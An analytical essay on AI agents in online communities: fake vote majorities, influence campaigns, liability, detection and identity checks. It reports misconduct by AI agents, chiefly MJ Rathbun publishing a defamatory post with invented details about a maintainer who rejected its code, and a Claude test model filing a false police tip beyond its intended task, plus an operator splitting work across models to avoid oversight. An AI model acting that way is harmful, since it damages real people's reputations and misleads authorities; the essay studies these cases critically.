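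Votes are easier to distort than discussion. Suppose 60 people vote for answer A and 40 for answer B. An operator with 30 accounts can lift B to 70 and put it at the top of the page without changing anyone's mind. Soon after a post appears, when only five people have voted, three or four accounts may be enough. Later readers see B first, and some never reach A, so real votes begin to follow the false ones. *Bots as Virtual Confederates* (2016) mentions several earlier studies in which artificially raising an item's popularity led to further gains. Labels can't help, because readers see only the vote total.

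Some operators already fake conversations. In 2025, OpenAI described a Chinese operation that it called "Sneer Review". One account, often opened just for that purpose, would post a comment, and a series of others would reply. The operation's posts about the closure of the US aid agency USAID took both sides, according to WEKU (2025), so a reader could have mistaken them for a real argument.

Identical wording once exposed such networks, but agents can vary their wording. The four accounts that flooded Moltbook varied their comments more than ordinary agents did. Li measured how similar each account's comments were to one another, and these four averaged 0.157, compared with 0.258 for other accounts. Li suggests that the operator used a range of prompt templates.

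### What real campaigns have achieved

Campaigns that companies have caught so far mostly failed to reach people through comments. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI said in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned accounts behind one Russian and one Iranian campaign. The Iranian operators generated batches of comments in English and Persian, which drew relatively few likes, views or replies (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

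They did better by imitating journalists. Under seven invented names, they placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million followers on Facebook. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI found that, in both campaigns, stories placed in established media reached more people than fake social media accounts did. The Russian operators also impersonated a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding an event about a Ukrainian nationalist, which provoked a response from a member of the European Parliament. They used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and less to make fakes.

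Earlier cases are similar. One operation set out to flood Facebook's comment sections, but OpenAI found no comment from it with more than nine replies, likes or shares, and most had none. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a campaign of Chinese origin against American data centres that showed no sign of spreading beyond its own accounts. The best-known operation from before generative AI, which Russia's Internet Research Agency ran on Twitter in 2016, had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues cite that finding but argue that agents would remove limits of cost and speed that held back human operators.

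The simplest explanation is that writing was never the hard part of these campaigns. Ben Nimmo, who investigates them for OpenAI, said in a 2024 article carried by KQED that AI helps operators produce more material but doesn't solve the problem of getting it in front of people in a credible way.

This evidence is reassuring about clumsy campaigns on large social networks, but incomplete. OpenAI can report only the operations it finds, and the most convincing ones are presumably the hardest to find. It mainly sees how people use its own models, and it has some interest in concluding that the harm was small. Likes and replies also miss some influence, because people can believe a comment without reacting to it, and an account that only votes posts nothing for them to like or answer.

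More importantly, a comment under a popular TikTok or Facebook video competes with thousands of others, while someone who asks a question on a small forum will probably read every answer. The same is true of r/changemyview, where posters come to read replies and say which ones changed their views, so the Zurich accounts had a ready audience. The failure of comment spam elsewhere is therefore little reason for people on a small forum to feel safe, although such a forum is also a less tempting target for anyone who wants to sway an election.

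### Which permissions matter, and who escapes them

Site operators worried about one very persuasive agent should first consider restricting its replies. Letting it speak only when summoned protects people who never wanted to argue with it. Limiting the length and number of its replies would reduce its advantage over human members, but might make it less useful to the person who summoned it. Banning it from starting conversations would help less, because the strongest persuasive effects came from back-and-forth exchanges.

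Disguise has more to do with the account than with any of the four permissions, because a site that takes an agent for a person usually grants it all four. Labels address disguise directly when operators use them. Limits on reading would also have stopped the Zurich researchers from profiling people, which was wrong in itself even if it earned them few extra deltas.

False consensus depends on voting and on how many accounts one operator controls. A site loses almost nothing by refusing votes to agents, since an agent can explain its opinion in a comment. Any limit on comments or new threads should apply to the operator, as on Moltbook, not to each account.

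The rules of a tool channel don't bind an operator who never uses it. The Zurich researchers knew that r/changemyview prohibited AI-generated comments and posted them anyway. A labelled channel would have been no use to them, because their experiment required concealment, as does faking a majority. Schroeder and colleagues favour stronger proof that a person is behind an account, but they warn that many people lack identity documents and that operators can hijack verified accounts.

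A channel can help against such operators indirectly. Once honest agents have a place to post, moderators can remove an agent for being disguised, without having to show that its comments are false or harmful. But labels may also make disguise more rewarding. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, 39% of the participants who saw no label thought a person had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. On a site where many agents carry labels, more readers would probably take a missing label as a sign of a person. The more disguised agents the site catches, the more readers can trust that sign. Reddit's spam filters eventually hid the posts of 21 of the 34 Zurich accounts and missed the other 13, according to Administrata's copy of 404 Media's report.

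## Who answers for what an agent posts

When a site removes a disguised agent, the person who ran it can open another account in a few minutes. They lose the reputation the old account had built up, but a week-old agent has almost none.

To hold someone to account for an agent's posts, other people must be able to find out who is responsible, and that person must be able to stop the agent and must face consequences for its misconduct. Banning the agent is not enough. The agent can't be held to account in its operator's place, because it has no money to pay compensation and no standing it would mind losing. In the best-documented dispute of 2026, the operator could have stopped the agent at any time, but nobody knew who the operator was.

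### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Around 10 February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun opened a pull request on the charting library matplotlib. According to Longterm Wiki, the request replaced one function with a faster equivalent in three files, cutting the time for an operation by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Willison (2026) notes that it answered an issue labelled "Good first issue". The agent identified itself as running on OpenClaw and did not pose as a person.

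Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. As he recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), matplotlib accepts new code only if a person can show that they understand it. He had also set this issue aside for beginners. He had found the improvement himself and spent longer describing and measuring it than the change itself would have taken. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they would have refused it from anyone.

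One reader objected that giving this last reason first would have avoided the dispute. That may be true, but the maintainers had to examine the idea to find the problem, and the rule about human contributors exists partly to spare them that work.

The agent replied in the thread with a link to a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It had searched Shambaugh's past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, looked up personal information about him, and presented invented details as fact. It blamed his decision on "insecurity, plain and simple". In a second post, it listed lessons from the episode, including "Research is weaponizable". The agent later apologised in the thread and on its blog, but the attack stayed online and the agent kept sending changes to other projects.

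Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog. His count is informal and he was the person under attack, but it is easy to believe that people who read only the agent's version found it convincing.

The news site Ars Technica then added to the false material about Shambaugh by covering the story with quotations that an AI had made up and attributed to him. This time readers knew whom to blame, whereas people angry with MJ Rathbun had only a username to complain to. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error, and its reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh considers this an example of accountability working, since a publication that invents quotations loses its readers' trust and has to earn it back.

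### What the operator said

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. In the account Shambaugh published, the operator describes the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

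The operator had told the agent to find projects, fix bugs, open pull requests, answer comments and blog about its work, and to schedule all of this itself. After that, they mostly sent messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on a pull request, they usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The operator said they neither ordered the attack nor read it before it appeared. When the agent told them about the angry reaction, they replied that it should "act more professional".

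The operator also released the file that set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down if it was right. Other instructions, in cruder words, were not to be nasty and not to leak private information. The file had no instructions to attack anyone. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

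Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent, only a person pretending to be one. His main evidence is the account's activity, which continued day and night for 59 hours. The attack came eight hours in, and the long posts followed each other too quickly for a person to have researched and written them. The agent also apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't look like the work of someone trying to cause trouble. But the operator is anonymous, could have messaged the agent at any point, and has shown nobody the full logs.

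The activity record is good evidence against a person posing as an agent. It is much weaker evidence for choosing between the other two explanations, because the record would look the same if an operator had typed "hit back" and left the agent running. The 75% and 20% probabilities given to those explanations therefore depend heavily on the operator's word and on guesses about motive.

Shambaugh thinks it matters little whether the operator ordered the attack, since either way attacking someone's reputation has become easy. That is right for the person under attack, but the difference matters more when deciding what the operator did wrong. An operator who ordered the attack meant to cause harm, while one who never checked what the agent was doing was careless. One reader of Shambaugh's first post pointed out that blackmail is a crime of intent, so someone who told an agent only to contribute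 code would probably not be guilty if it blackmailed a maintainer.

MJ Rathbun's operator could have insisted on seeing posts before they went up, taken away the agent's GitHub login or switched it off. The agent nevertheless posted a comment, quoted by Shambaugh, defending the operator on the grounds that a boss can discipline or dismiss an employee, but an operator can do little to an agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack and did not explain why. Shambaugh asked them to shut it down, and activity on its GitHub account then stopped.

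A label would not have helped, because everyone already knew that MJ Rathbun was an agent. Labels show what kind of author posted something, but anyone with a complaint needs to know which person is responsible. X links each labelled bot to a human-managed account, though that account may use a pseudonym. TomWikiAssist gave Wikipedia's editors what it said was its operator's name, but only after they had blocked it. Many open-source policies make the contributor responsible, but when MJ Rathbun sent a change to SymPy, a member of that project wrote that "no human will be held accountable for what it's doing" (quoted by Manita and Amari).

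### A false tip from a known company

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model falsely claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting "anything destructive", but did not prohibit submitting forms.

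This case involved a form rather than a discussion, but it is a useful comparison because Anthropic was clearly responsible. It built the model, wrote the instructions, ran the test and could end it. Even so, the company took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". According to a police statement quoted in Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic ended the test the day it found the tip, and the company said it notified the police as soon as its technical review was complete. If told earlier, the police could have checked their own records during the review.

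Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and several similar cases as minimal. That was partly luck in the case of the Philadelphia tip. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip marked as spam and that it never reached investigators. A detective who read it would have found no name or contact details, and nothing to connect it with Anthropic.

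A known company can therefore be as hard to reach as an anonymous hobbyist if nothing in its agent's messages identifies it. The police depended on Anthropic to check its own logs and admit responsibility. Anthropic did so, and also informed the White House and the other government agencies involved. A company with customers and regulators has good reason to do this. MJ Rathbun's operator had no such reason, and came forward only because they could stay anonymous.

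### How the law divides responsibility

Nobody can usefully sue an agent, and a company can't easily avoid liability by blaming one. In 2024, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot on its website was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed. That case involved a company's own software on its own site, but when an agent posts on somebody else's forum, the operator, the developer of its model and the platform can each blame the others.

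**The operator.** In American law, a person suing for defamation generally has to prove that the defendant published a false statement of fact about them, was at fault, and caused harm. Since the Supreme Court decided *Gertz v. Robert Welch* in 1974, even a private person suing over a matter of public concern must show at least negligence. A public figure must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was.

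Much of MJ Rathbun's post would probably count as opinion, including the claim that Shambaugh was insecure. The post's invented details would be stronger grounds for a defamation claim. But liability depends on what the defendant knew or should have known, and an operator who never read the post would not have known that it contained invented details. The dispute would then be about whether the operator was careless to let the agent publish unread.

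The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test of carelessness in 1947. Someone is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

Skipping a precaution is careless when its cost (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of that harm (L). Suppose an operator spends $5 worth of time reading each of an agent's posts. If one post in 1,000 about software does $1,000 of damage, the expected harm is $1 per post, and skipping the check is reasonable. If one in 20 posts criticising a named person does $5,000 of damage, the expected harm is $250 per post, and skipping it is careless. These figures are invented, and courts rarely do such calculations, but the comparison suggests that an operator could sensibly let an agent discuss code freely and hold back anything it writes about a living person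 until somebody has read it.

No court seems to have decided whether an operator is liable for a defamatory post that an autonomous agent wrote and nobody reviewed. In a fairly similar case, a court in Hamburg, Germany, issued an interim injunction against xAI in September 2025 after its chatbot Grok wrote on X that taxpayers funded Campact, a campaign group. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement. But xAI both built Grok and ran the account, so the court did not have to decide whether the operator or the developer was responsible.

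European rules on AI may also not cover hobbyists. The EU's AI Act places duties on "deployers" of AI systems, and Manita and Amari argue that it can't resolve cases where the deployer is itself an agent with no legal standing. But the agent's operator seems the more natural deployer. The larger gap is that the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. That might well describe someone running a coding agent as an experiment.

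In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for the developer in *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. OpenAI won because the journalist had not believed the claim, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had been harmed. A developer could rely less on such warnings if an agent published the claim on a blog, because the blog's readers would not have seen them. But the developer could argue that the operator chose to let the agent publish.

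A claimant can also sue under product liability, arguing that the developer's design was defective. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with such claims against Character Technologies, whose chatbot her son had used heavily before he died by suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court made no final ruling on how far this theory extends.

In March 2026, a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, whose browser agent shopped on Amazon through customers' accounts. The judge found that a customer's permission did not amount to Amazon's. An appeals court then put the order on hold. If the judge's reasoning survives, a forum might be able to act against the company behind a browser agent as well as the person using it. But the decision concerned access to a site, so it wouldn't settle who is liable for what the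 agent writes.

ABC News reports that OpenAI also faces a lawsuit over agents that allegedly gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up, during a test. OpenAI was both developer and operator there, as Anthropic was in Philadelphia. Liability is less clear for agents like MJ Rathbun. A claimant would first have to find out which company's model wrote the post, and the operator had set up the agent so that no company could see everything it was doing.

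Under Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, courts may not treat a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The law would probably protect GitHub or a forum from a defamation claim over a post by a stranger's agent, as it does for a stranger's own comment. The protection is weaker when the platform runs the agent, because the law excludes content that the platform helped to create. Section 230 also covers "users", so an agent's operator might argue that the model's developer provided the text. A court could respond that the operator's instructions helped to create it, but neither argument has been properly tested.

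European platforms have less protection. In December 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Russmedia, the owner of a Romanian classified ads site where an anonymous advertiser had falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. The court held that data protection law requires such a site to identify ads containing sensitive personal data before publishing them, and to check that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's consent. It is unclear how far the ruling applies to ordinary forums. Where it does, a forum might need to know who is behind an agent that writes about people's health or sex lives.

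In the United States, someone can sue an agent's operator without knowing who the operator is, then ask the court to order the platform to hand over any identifying information it has. Courts usually require some evidence that the claim is sound before they unmask an anonymous speaker. The process costs money and takes months, and it may reveal only an email address that the operator created to set up the account.

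### Who pays for accountability

Shambaugh wants rules that make agents identifiable and traceable to their owners, hold operators liable, and require platforms to enforce all this. These rules wouldn't settle who bears the burden when an agent behaves well, as most presumably will.

| Remedy | Who bears the everyday cost | What misconduct costs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly named operator | The operator, in lost privacy | Reputation, and possibly a lawsuit | Harassment, or a false name |
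| Human sponsor | The member who vouches for the agent | The sponsor's standing | Shuts out people who know nobody |
| Deposit | The operator, in money tied up | The deposit | Unequal burden on rich and poor |
| Identifier known only to the platform | The platform, in checks and secure storage | All of the operator's accounts | A leak or misuse of the records |

A site can easily publish operators' names without checking them, but a dishonest operator can then give someone else's name. Checking requires documents and staff, so the site does most of the work that private identifiers would require but doesn't give operators the privacy.

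Sponsorship would suit a small forum or code project where members know each other. An established member would vouch for the agent, answer complaints about it and lose privileges if it caused trouble. The sponsor needs a way to suspend the agent's account, since otherwise they would be answering for something they can't control. Few people would risk their privileges for a stranger's agent, so most agents admitted this way would be run by existing members.

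One reader of Shambaugh's last post suggested charging agents the equivalent of $100 in bitcoin for each pull request. Another wondered whether a determined agent might extort the money from somebody. A returnable deposit would be fairer to operators whose agents do good work. Its expected cost is:

expected loss = chance of losing the deposit × size of the deposit

If each request required a $100 deposit, and careless operators forfeited 30% of their deposits while careful operators forfeited 2% through maintainers' mistakes, the expected losses per request would be $30 and $2. Sending a hundred requests at once would also tie up $10,000. This would make flooding expensive, but a $100 deposit is much harder for a student in Lagos to afford than for an advertising agency in London. Maintainers should not keep the forfeited money, because it would give them a reason to reject honest work.

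An identifier known only to the platform would require operators to prove who they are once. Other members would see a code or pseudonym that stayed the same across all of an operator's agents. The platform could then enforce a ban across the operator's accounts, and a court could still order it to reveal the name. This would not stop attacks published elsewhere, such as on a blog with another host. For large sites it still looks like the best of these options, because it makes bans harder to evade and doesn't reveal every operator's identity to the public.

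Any of these would work better with a deadline. A site could forward a serious complaint to the operator and suspend the agent if no person replied within a day. If GitHub had applied such a rule to MJ Rathbun, either the operator would have come forward or the agent would have lost its account within about a day, but it carried on for almost a week. The rule would need protection against false complaints, since anyone who disliked an agent could otherwise file them to keep its operator busy.

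### The objection from anonymity

People often have good reasons to write anonymously. An employee may be exposing fraud, or a patient may want to discuss an illness without telling their family. If running an agent requires identification, some of these people will lose a tool that others can use freely. Operators can have reason to fear exposure too. Shambaugh found clues to the location and background of MJ Rathbun's operator, but kept them to himself because he did not want to start a witch hunt. He had also invited the operator to contact him anonymously. Without that offer, the public might never have seen the agent's instructions.

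Stored identity records can also leak. In October 2025, Discord announced that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents through a company that handled its customer support. South Korea introduced a broader rule in 2007, requiring large websites to verify the identities of people who posted. Its Constitutional Court struck the law down in 2012, finding no clear evidence that illegal posts had fallen.

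Supporters of identification can reply that South Korea's law covered everyone who posted, while theirs would cover only people who let software post unattended. The employee exposing fraud could still post under a pseudonym, and could use an agent to draft the post if they read it before it went out. They would lose the ability to publish anonymously without reading what they publish. That would matter little to most whistleblowers, who presumably want to check such a document themselves, but more to someone who wants to run a hundred accounts.

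This reply justifies asking operators to identify themselves to a platform. It is a much weaker reason to publish their names, since other members can get a complaint answered or an agent stopped without knowing where its operator lives. It also depends on a site being able to tell an unattended agent from a person who prefers to stay anonymous. A site that guesses badly will demand documents from the people the exception was meant to protect.

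## Finding agents that carry no label

Every arrangement except open membership gives an agent's account fewer rights than a person's, so an agent gains rights by passing for a person. A site can enforce such a rule only if it can find undeclared agents. Under open membership, agents are full members and gain much less from disguise, though the site's moderators may still want to know whether one operator runs many accounts.

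### What gives an agent away

Timing is one of the easiest signals to collect. Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026) carries a TechCrunch report that Reddit checks how quickly an account tries to write or post, among other account signals. If an account posts 300 words two seconds after opening a thread, software almost certainly produced them. But a person may have pasted them in, and a slow account may still be an agent.

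Sites also examine the technical traces accounts leave. In 2021, a fault at Reddit showed a moderator called lyra the private notes of its spam filter. *A peek into Reddit's anti-spam internals* (lyra, 2026) reports that the notes included an account's age, the number of complaints about it, and details of its network and browser. Reddit has probably changed the filter since. Such traces can link hundreds of accounts run from one place, but they are less useful against a single agent working in its owner's browser, because most of the traces are the owner's.

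Writing style is weaker evidence that an agent runs an account, because a person may be posting text that a model wrote. Reddit allows this, so even a perfect detector of AI text would flag many accounts that break no site-wide rule. It would suit Hacker News better, which bans both AI-generated and AI-edited comments. Early detectors also wrongly flagged many essays by people who had learned English as a second language, the group that a ban on edited comments already burdens most.

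Other members sometimes notice what software misses, such as an account that has described two different childhoods. Reddit plans to use such observations and, according to PPC Land, will count both formal reports and remarks in which users call another account a bot. People could abuse this to force checks on someone whose opinions they dislike. One Slashdot commenter noticed that Reddit users already call comments AI-written to dismiss them.

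Some accounts are only partly automated. A volunteer moderator may write every comment by hand but use a script for repetitive chores. PPC Land reports that such an account could receive Reddit's [App] label, which would mislead readers into thinking they were talking to software.

### Why most flagged accounts may be people

Even a detector that seems accurate can flag more people than agents. Suppose a site has 2,000 accounts run by agents and 98,000 run by people. A detector that catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 2% of people would flag 1,800 agents and 1,960 people, so 52% of the flagged accounts would belong to people.

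In general, if agents make up a share p of the accounts, and the detector catches a share c of agents and wrongly flags a share f of people, then:

share of flagged accounts that are agents = pc ÷ (pc + (1 − p)f)

The table changes one assumption at a time. All the figures are invented.

| Assumption | Agents flagged | People flagged | Agents among flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1,800 | 1,960 | 48% |
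| The detector catches 99% of agents | 1,980 | 1,960 | 50% |
| The detector wrongly flags 0.1% of people | 1,800 | 98 | 95% |
| Agents are 20% of accounts | 18,000 | 1,600 | 92% |
| Agents are 0.2% of accounts | 180 | 1,996 | 8% |

The result improves a great deal when a detector wrongly flags fewer people, but hardly at all when it catches more agents. The last two rows also show that the same detector can work well on a site with many agents and badly on a forum with very few. A forum that buys a detector should therefore ask how often it wrongly flags people, and test it on the forum's own members before acting on the results.

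A site can reduce the harm by checking flagged accounts before restricting them. Suppose it asks all 3,760 flagged accounts to prove that a person is present. If 5% of the people fail or refuse, 98 of them lose access. If operators pass the check on behalf of 40% of the agents, the site restricts the other 1,080. About 92% of the restricted accounts are then agents, which is much fairer than acting on the flag alone. But the 720 agents that passed and the 200 that the detector missed remain, so the site has stopped only 54% of its agents.

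This calculation assumes that errors in the two steps are unrelated. But someone who relies on software to navigate a site because of a disability may be more likely to trigger the detector and may also find a camera check harder. They could fail both steps for the same reason, so the site would need to give them another way to appeal.

### Checks and sweeps

Reddit announced in March 2026 that it removes about 100,000 accounts a day on average, a rate it had already kept up for a long time. 24matins' *Reddit dégaine sa propre IA pour freiner le spam* (2026) describes models that screen for bots from the moment an account opens. Hutchinson's *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views* (2026) says Reddit stops about 25,000 spam posts and comments each day. If these counts cover the same activity, Reddit removes about four accounts for every post or comment it stops, so many of the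 accounts probably never post. The large total is therefore weak evidence of how well Reddit finds an agent that behaves like an ordinary member for months.

In the University of Zurich's experiment, Reddit's filters eventually hid the posts of about 62% of the accounts. This gives a rough idea of how many unlabelled agents a platform can find, though the sample is small and dates from early 2025.

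Reddit may restrict suspicious accounts that can't confirm that a person is behind them. In March, it planned to start with methods built into people's devices, such as Face ID and passkeys, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. A passkey is a login key, stored on a device or in a password manager, that the owner usually unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN. Reddit acknowledged in its own post that a passkey shows only that "a human probably did something" (quoted in Biometric Update). Passkeys don't show that different accounts belong to different people.

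X began similar checks in October 2026. *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that when an account's activity suggests a bot, X asks the user to send a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID. X also plans to let people wave a hand in front of the camera. *Explaining liveness detection* (Rijo, 2026) defines the technique as deciding whether a face, finger or voice belongs to a living person at the sensor, rather than to something like a photograph. The technique can fail. *Google testing controversial webcam-based reCAPTCHA that asks for a hand scan* (James, 2026) reports that testers had already beaten a hand check.

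Even a perfect liveness check covers only the moment when somebody takes it, so an operator can pass it and then let the agent carry on. The check may mainly affect people who run many accounts. If it takes a minute and X requires it of each account once a month, an operator spends a minute a month on one agent but almost 17 hours on 1,000. The check is therefore a better defence against floods and false majorities than against a single disguised agent.

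X also removes accounts in large sweeps, and in July it took down 42,000 chatbot accounts. It hasn't said how many people it caught by mistake, or how many operators were behind the accounts. Search Engine Journal quotes Nikita Bier of X on one spammer who changed methods 40 times in six months as X blocked each one. Bier said X now responded within 12 to 18 hours to a problem that would once have lasted months. A detector tested on last month's agents may therefore perform much worse on this month's, and a forum run by volunteers can't rewrite its defences overnight.

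How much a mistake harms someone depends mostly on the appeal. One X user who received a spam notice asked for a review and had the account back about 12 hours later. PPC Land reports that Instagram wrongly flagged a woman as automated and did not restore her account after she sent video recordings of herself. It offered no appeal to a human. The 1,960 people wrongly flagged in the example would spend about 33 hours altogether if each had to complete a one-minute check, but if they all lost their accounts, some would lose years of contacts.

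In November, X showed examples of a milder response, automatic labels on posts that seem to involve AI. Hutchinson (2026), in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, explains that the labels will show how AI was used and why X flagged the post, so that users can dispute mistakes. X hopes to train its detector on their answers. A wrong label does less damage than a suspension, though people may share the post less. Training on disputes is riskier, because the users who object won't be typical, and some will be spammers disputing correct labels. X's labels, like Meta's, describe the post and not who runs the account.

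### Why Digg closed

Digg, a site where members vote on links, had much less time to learn how to find agents. Its founder, Kevin Rose, bought back the brand in 2025. The new version opened to the public on 14 January 2026 and closed two months later. According to TechSpot (2026), spammers arrived soon after it opened to exploit the brand's remaining recognition.

Digg's chief executive, Justin Mezzell, said the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside companies' products, but that "none of it was enough" (quoted by Slashdot). Digg used votes to decide what readers saw, and it could no longer tell which votes came from people. A new site is especially vulnerable to false votes because it has no long-standing members whose behaviour it can compare with a newcomer's, and few real votes to outweigh the false ones.

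Mezzell's account does not prove that agents caused Digg to fail. He also blamed the difficulty of attracting people from established rivals such as Reddit, and a company has some reason to emphasise a problem that others share. Digg might have failed even without agents, or it might have survived them if it had had more members. It planned to rebuild with a smaller team and a different approach to bots.

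Small sites can check newcomers by hand instead. A commenter on Slashdot pointed out that people already have to email its administrators for an account. This suits a site that gains a few members a week, but administrators who judge applications by their text face the same problem aphyr had with Mastodon applications. Another commenter proposed a small fee per account, which would make it expensive to open a thousand accounts, though some people couldn't afford even one.

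### Proving "one person" without a name

A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person and has only one such credential. Steve Huffman of Reddit said the internet needs a system in which "account information, usage data, and identity never mix", and gave World ID as an example. World ID comes from Tools for Humanity, which Sam Altman co-founded.

World checks for duplicates by photographing people's irises with a device called the Orb. If nobody with a matching iris has enrolled, the person can get a credential. The details vary between systems, but a typical design then works as follows. The person's phone creates a secret number, and the issuer adds a scrambled version of it to a public list. When the person joins a forum, the phone proves that it holds a secret matching an entry on the list, without revealing which entry. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge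 proof. The phone also calculates a number for that forum:

forum number = scramble(secret, name of forum)

The same secret and forum always give the same number, but nobody can work out the secret from the number. If the person tries to open a second account, the forum gets the same number and can refuse. It can also ban the number without learning the person's name. A different forum gets a different number, so the two can't combine their records to track one person.

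This is close to what Reddit says it wants. According to Help Net Security, Reddit has promised that any system it uses will keep people's real identities from Reddit, and their usernames and activity from outside companies. Such a system would also give a platform a private identifier for each operator. A forum could then allow each holder one ordinary account and one labelled agent, so five members who each wanted to bring 100 agents to a thread could bring only five in total.

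But the credential can't prove that the person wrote a post. The calculation uses a secret and the name of a forum, not what the account later publishes. A forum could ask for a new proof with every post, but that would show only that someone approved the post, perhaps without reading it. Proving authorship would require watching people write, which hardly any forum would want to do. The credential therefore suits a site like Reddit, which wants a person behind each account, much better than it suits Hacker News, which wants people to write their own comments.

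People can also rent out their credentials. Suppose the going rate were $5 a month. Thirty accounts, enough to reverse the vote between two answers in a small thread, would cost $150 a month instead of almost nothing. That might discourage a hobbyist with a grudge, but not a company launching a product. Members must also trust the issuer, which could issue credentials to people who don't exist.

Few forums could require such a credential yet. ZURB's *Your face is the new password reset* notes that World has struggled to win people over despite partnerships with Tinder, Zoom and Docusign. Many people will refuse to let a private company scan their eyes, even if little of the data reaches the forum. More people have government documents, but Reddit calls services that check them the "least secure, least private, and least preferred" option and plans to use these services only where the law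 requires it.

### Agents that sign their requests

A site can also let honest agents prove what they are. Programs have long been able to send a name with each request to a website, but any other program can send the same name. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, replaces the name with a digital signature.

The company behind an agent creates two matching keys. It keeps one private and publishes the other on its website. The agent signs each request with the private key, and the signature covers the address of the site it is visiting and an expiry time. The site fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. An impostor who copied the signature couldn't use it on another site or after it had expired.

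The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on the method in 2025, and companies began using draft versions. That year OpenAI's ChatGPT agent started signing its requests, and Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, began accepting such signatures. In 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology started a wider effort on standards for agents, including how they identify themselves and prove what they are allowed to do. Much of the early work concerned agents that read pages or shop, so forums would still have to decide what a signed agent may post.

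If Anthropic's model had signed its requests and the police website had kept the signatures, the police could have traced the false tip in Philadelphia to Anthropic without waiting for the company to tell them. A forum could label every post that arrives with an agent's signature, so readers wouldn't depend on the operator remembering to add a label.

The signature identifies whoever holds the key. For an agent run by a large company, that is the company, not the customer who gave the agent its task. Someone running OpenClaw at home could create a key under a web address that reveals nothing about them, or not sign at all. A missing signature doesn't show that an account is a disguised agent, because people's browsers don't send one either. Signatures can therefore reduce the number of accounts a site is unsure about, but only if operators choose to use them.

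### When an operator does better to use the label

A simple model, with invented figures, shows how an operator might choose. Suppose that running a disguised agent is worth 10 to the operator and running a labelled one is worth 6, because the site limits what it can do. If the site catches the disguised agent, the operator loses the 10 and suffers a further cost of 20, such as a ban on all their accounts. With a chance q of being caught, hiding is worth on average:

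10(1 − q) − 20q = 10 − 30q

The operator gains more by labelling an agent when 10 − 30q is less than 6, which happens once q, the chance of being caught, passes about 13%. If the site bans labelled agents, the operator's only alternative to running an unlabelled one is to stay away and gain nothing. Staying away is then better only when 10 − 30q is below zero, which requires q to exceed 33%.

If the site catches fewer than 13% of disguised agents, operators like this one will hide their agents under either policy. Above 33%, a ban keeps these operators out, while a labelled channel leads them to label their agents. The policies differ most between those figures. If a site catches 20%, for example, the operator would use a labelled channel if there were one but hide its agent under a strict ban, so the ban would leave readers knowing less about who was writing.

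A ban also requires a site to catch more agents, which means wrongly flagging more people. Suppose the site with 98,000 human accounts can use a cautious setting, which catches 20% of agents and wrongly flags 0.05% of people, or a strict one, which catches 40% and wrongly flags 0.5%. The cautious setting is enough to make labelling worthwhile, and it wrongly flags 49 people. To make a ban work, the site needs the strict setting, which wrongly flags 490.

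The thresholds vary greatly with how much the operator has to lose:

| Operator | Further cost of being caught | Chance needed if labels are allowed | Chance needed under a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20 | 13% | 33% |
| Spammer who can easily replace an account | 1 | 36% | 91% |
| Local society with years of contacts on the site | 100 | 4% | 9% |

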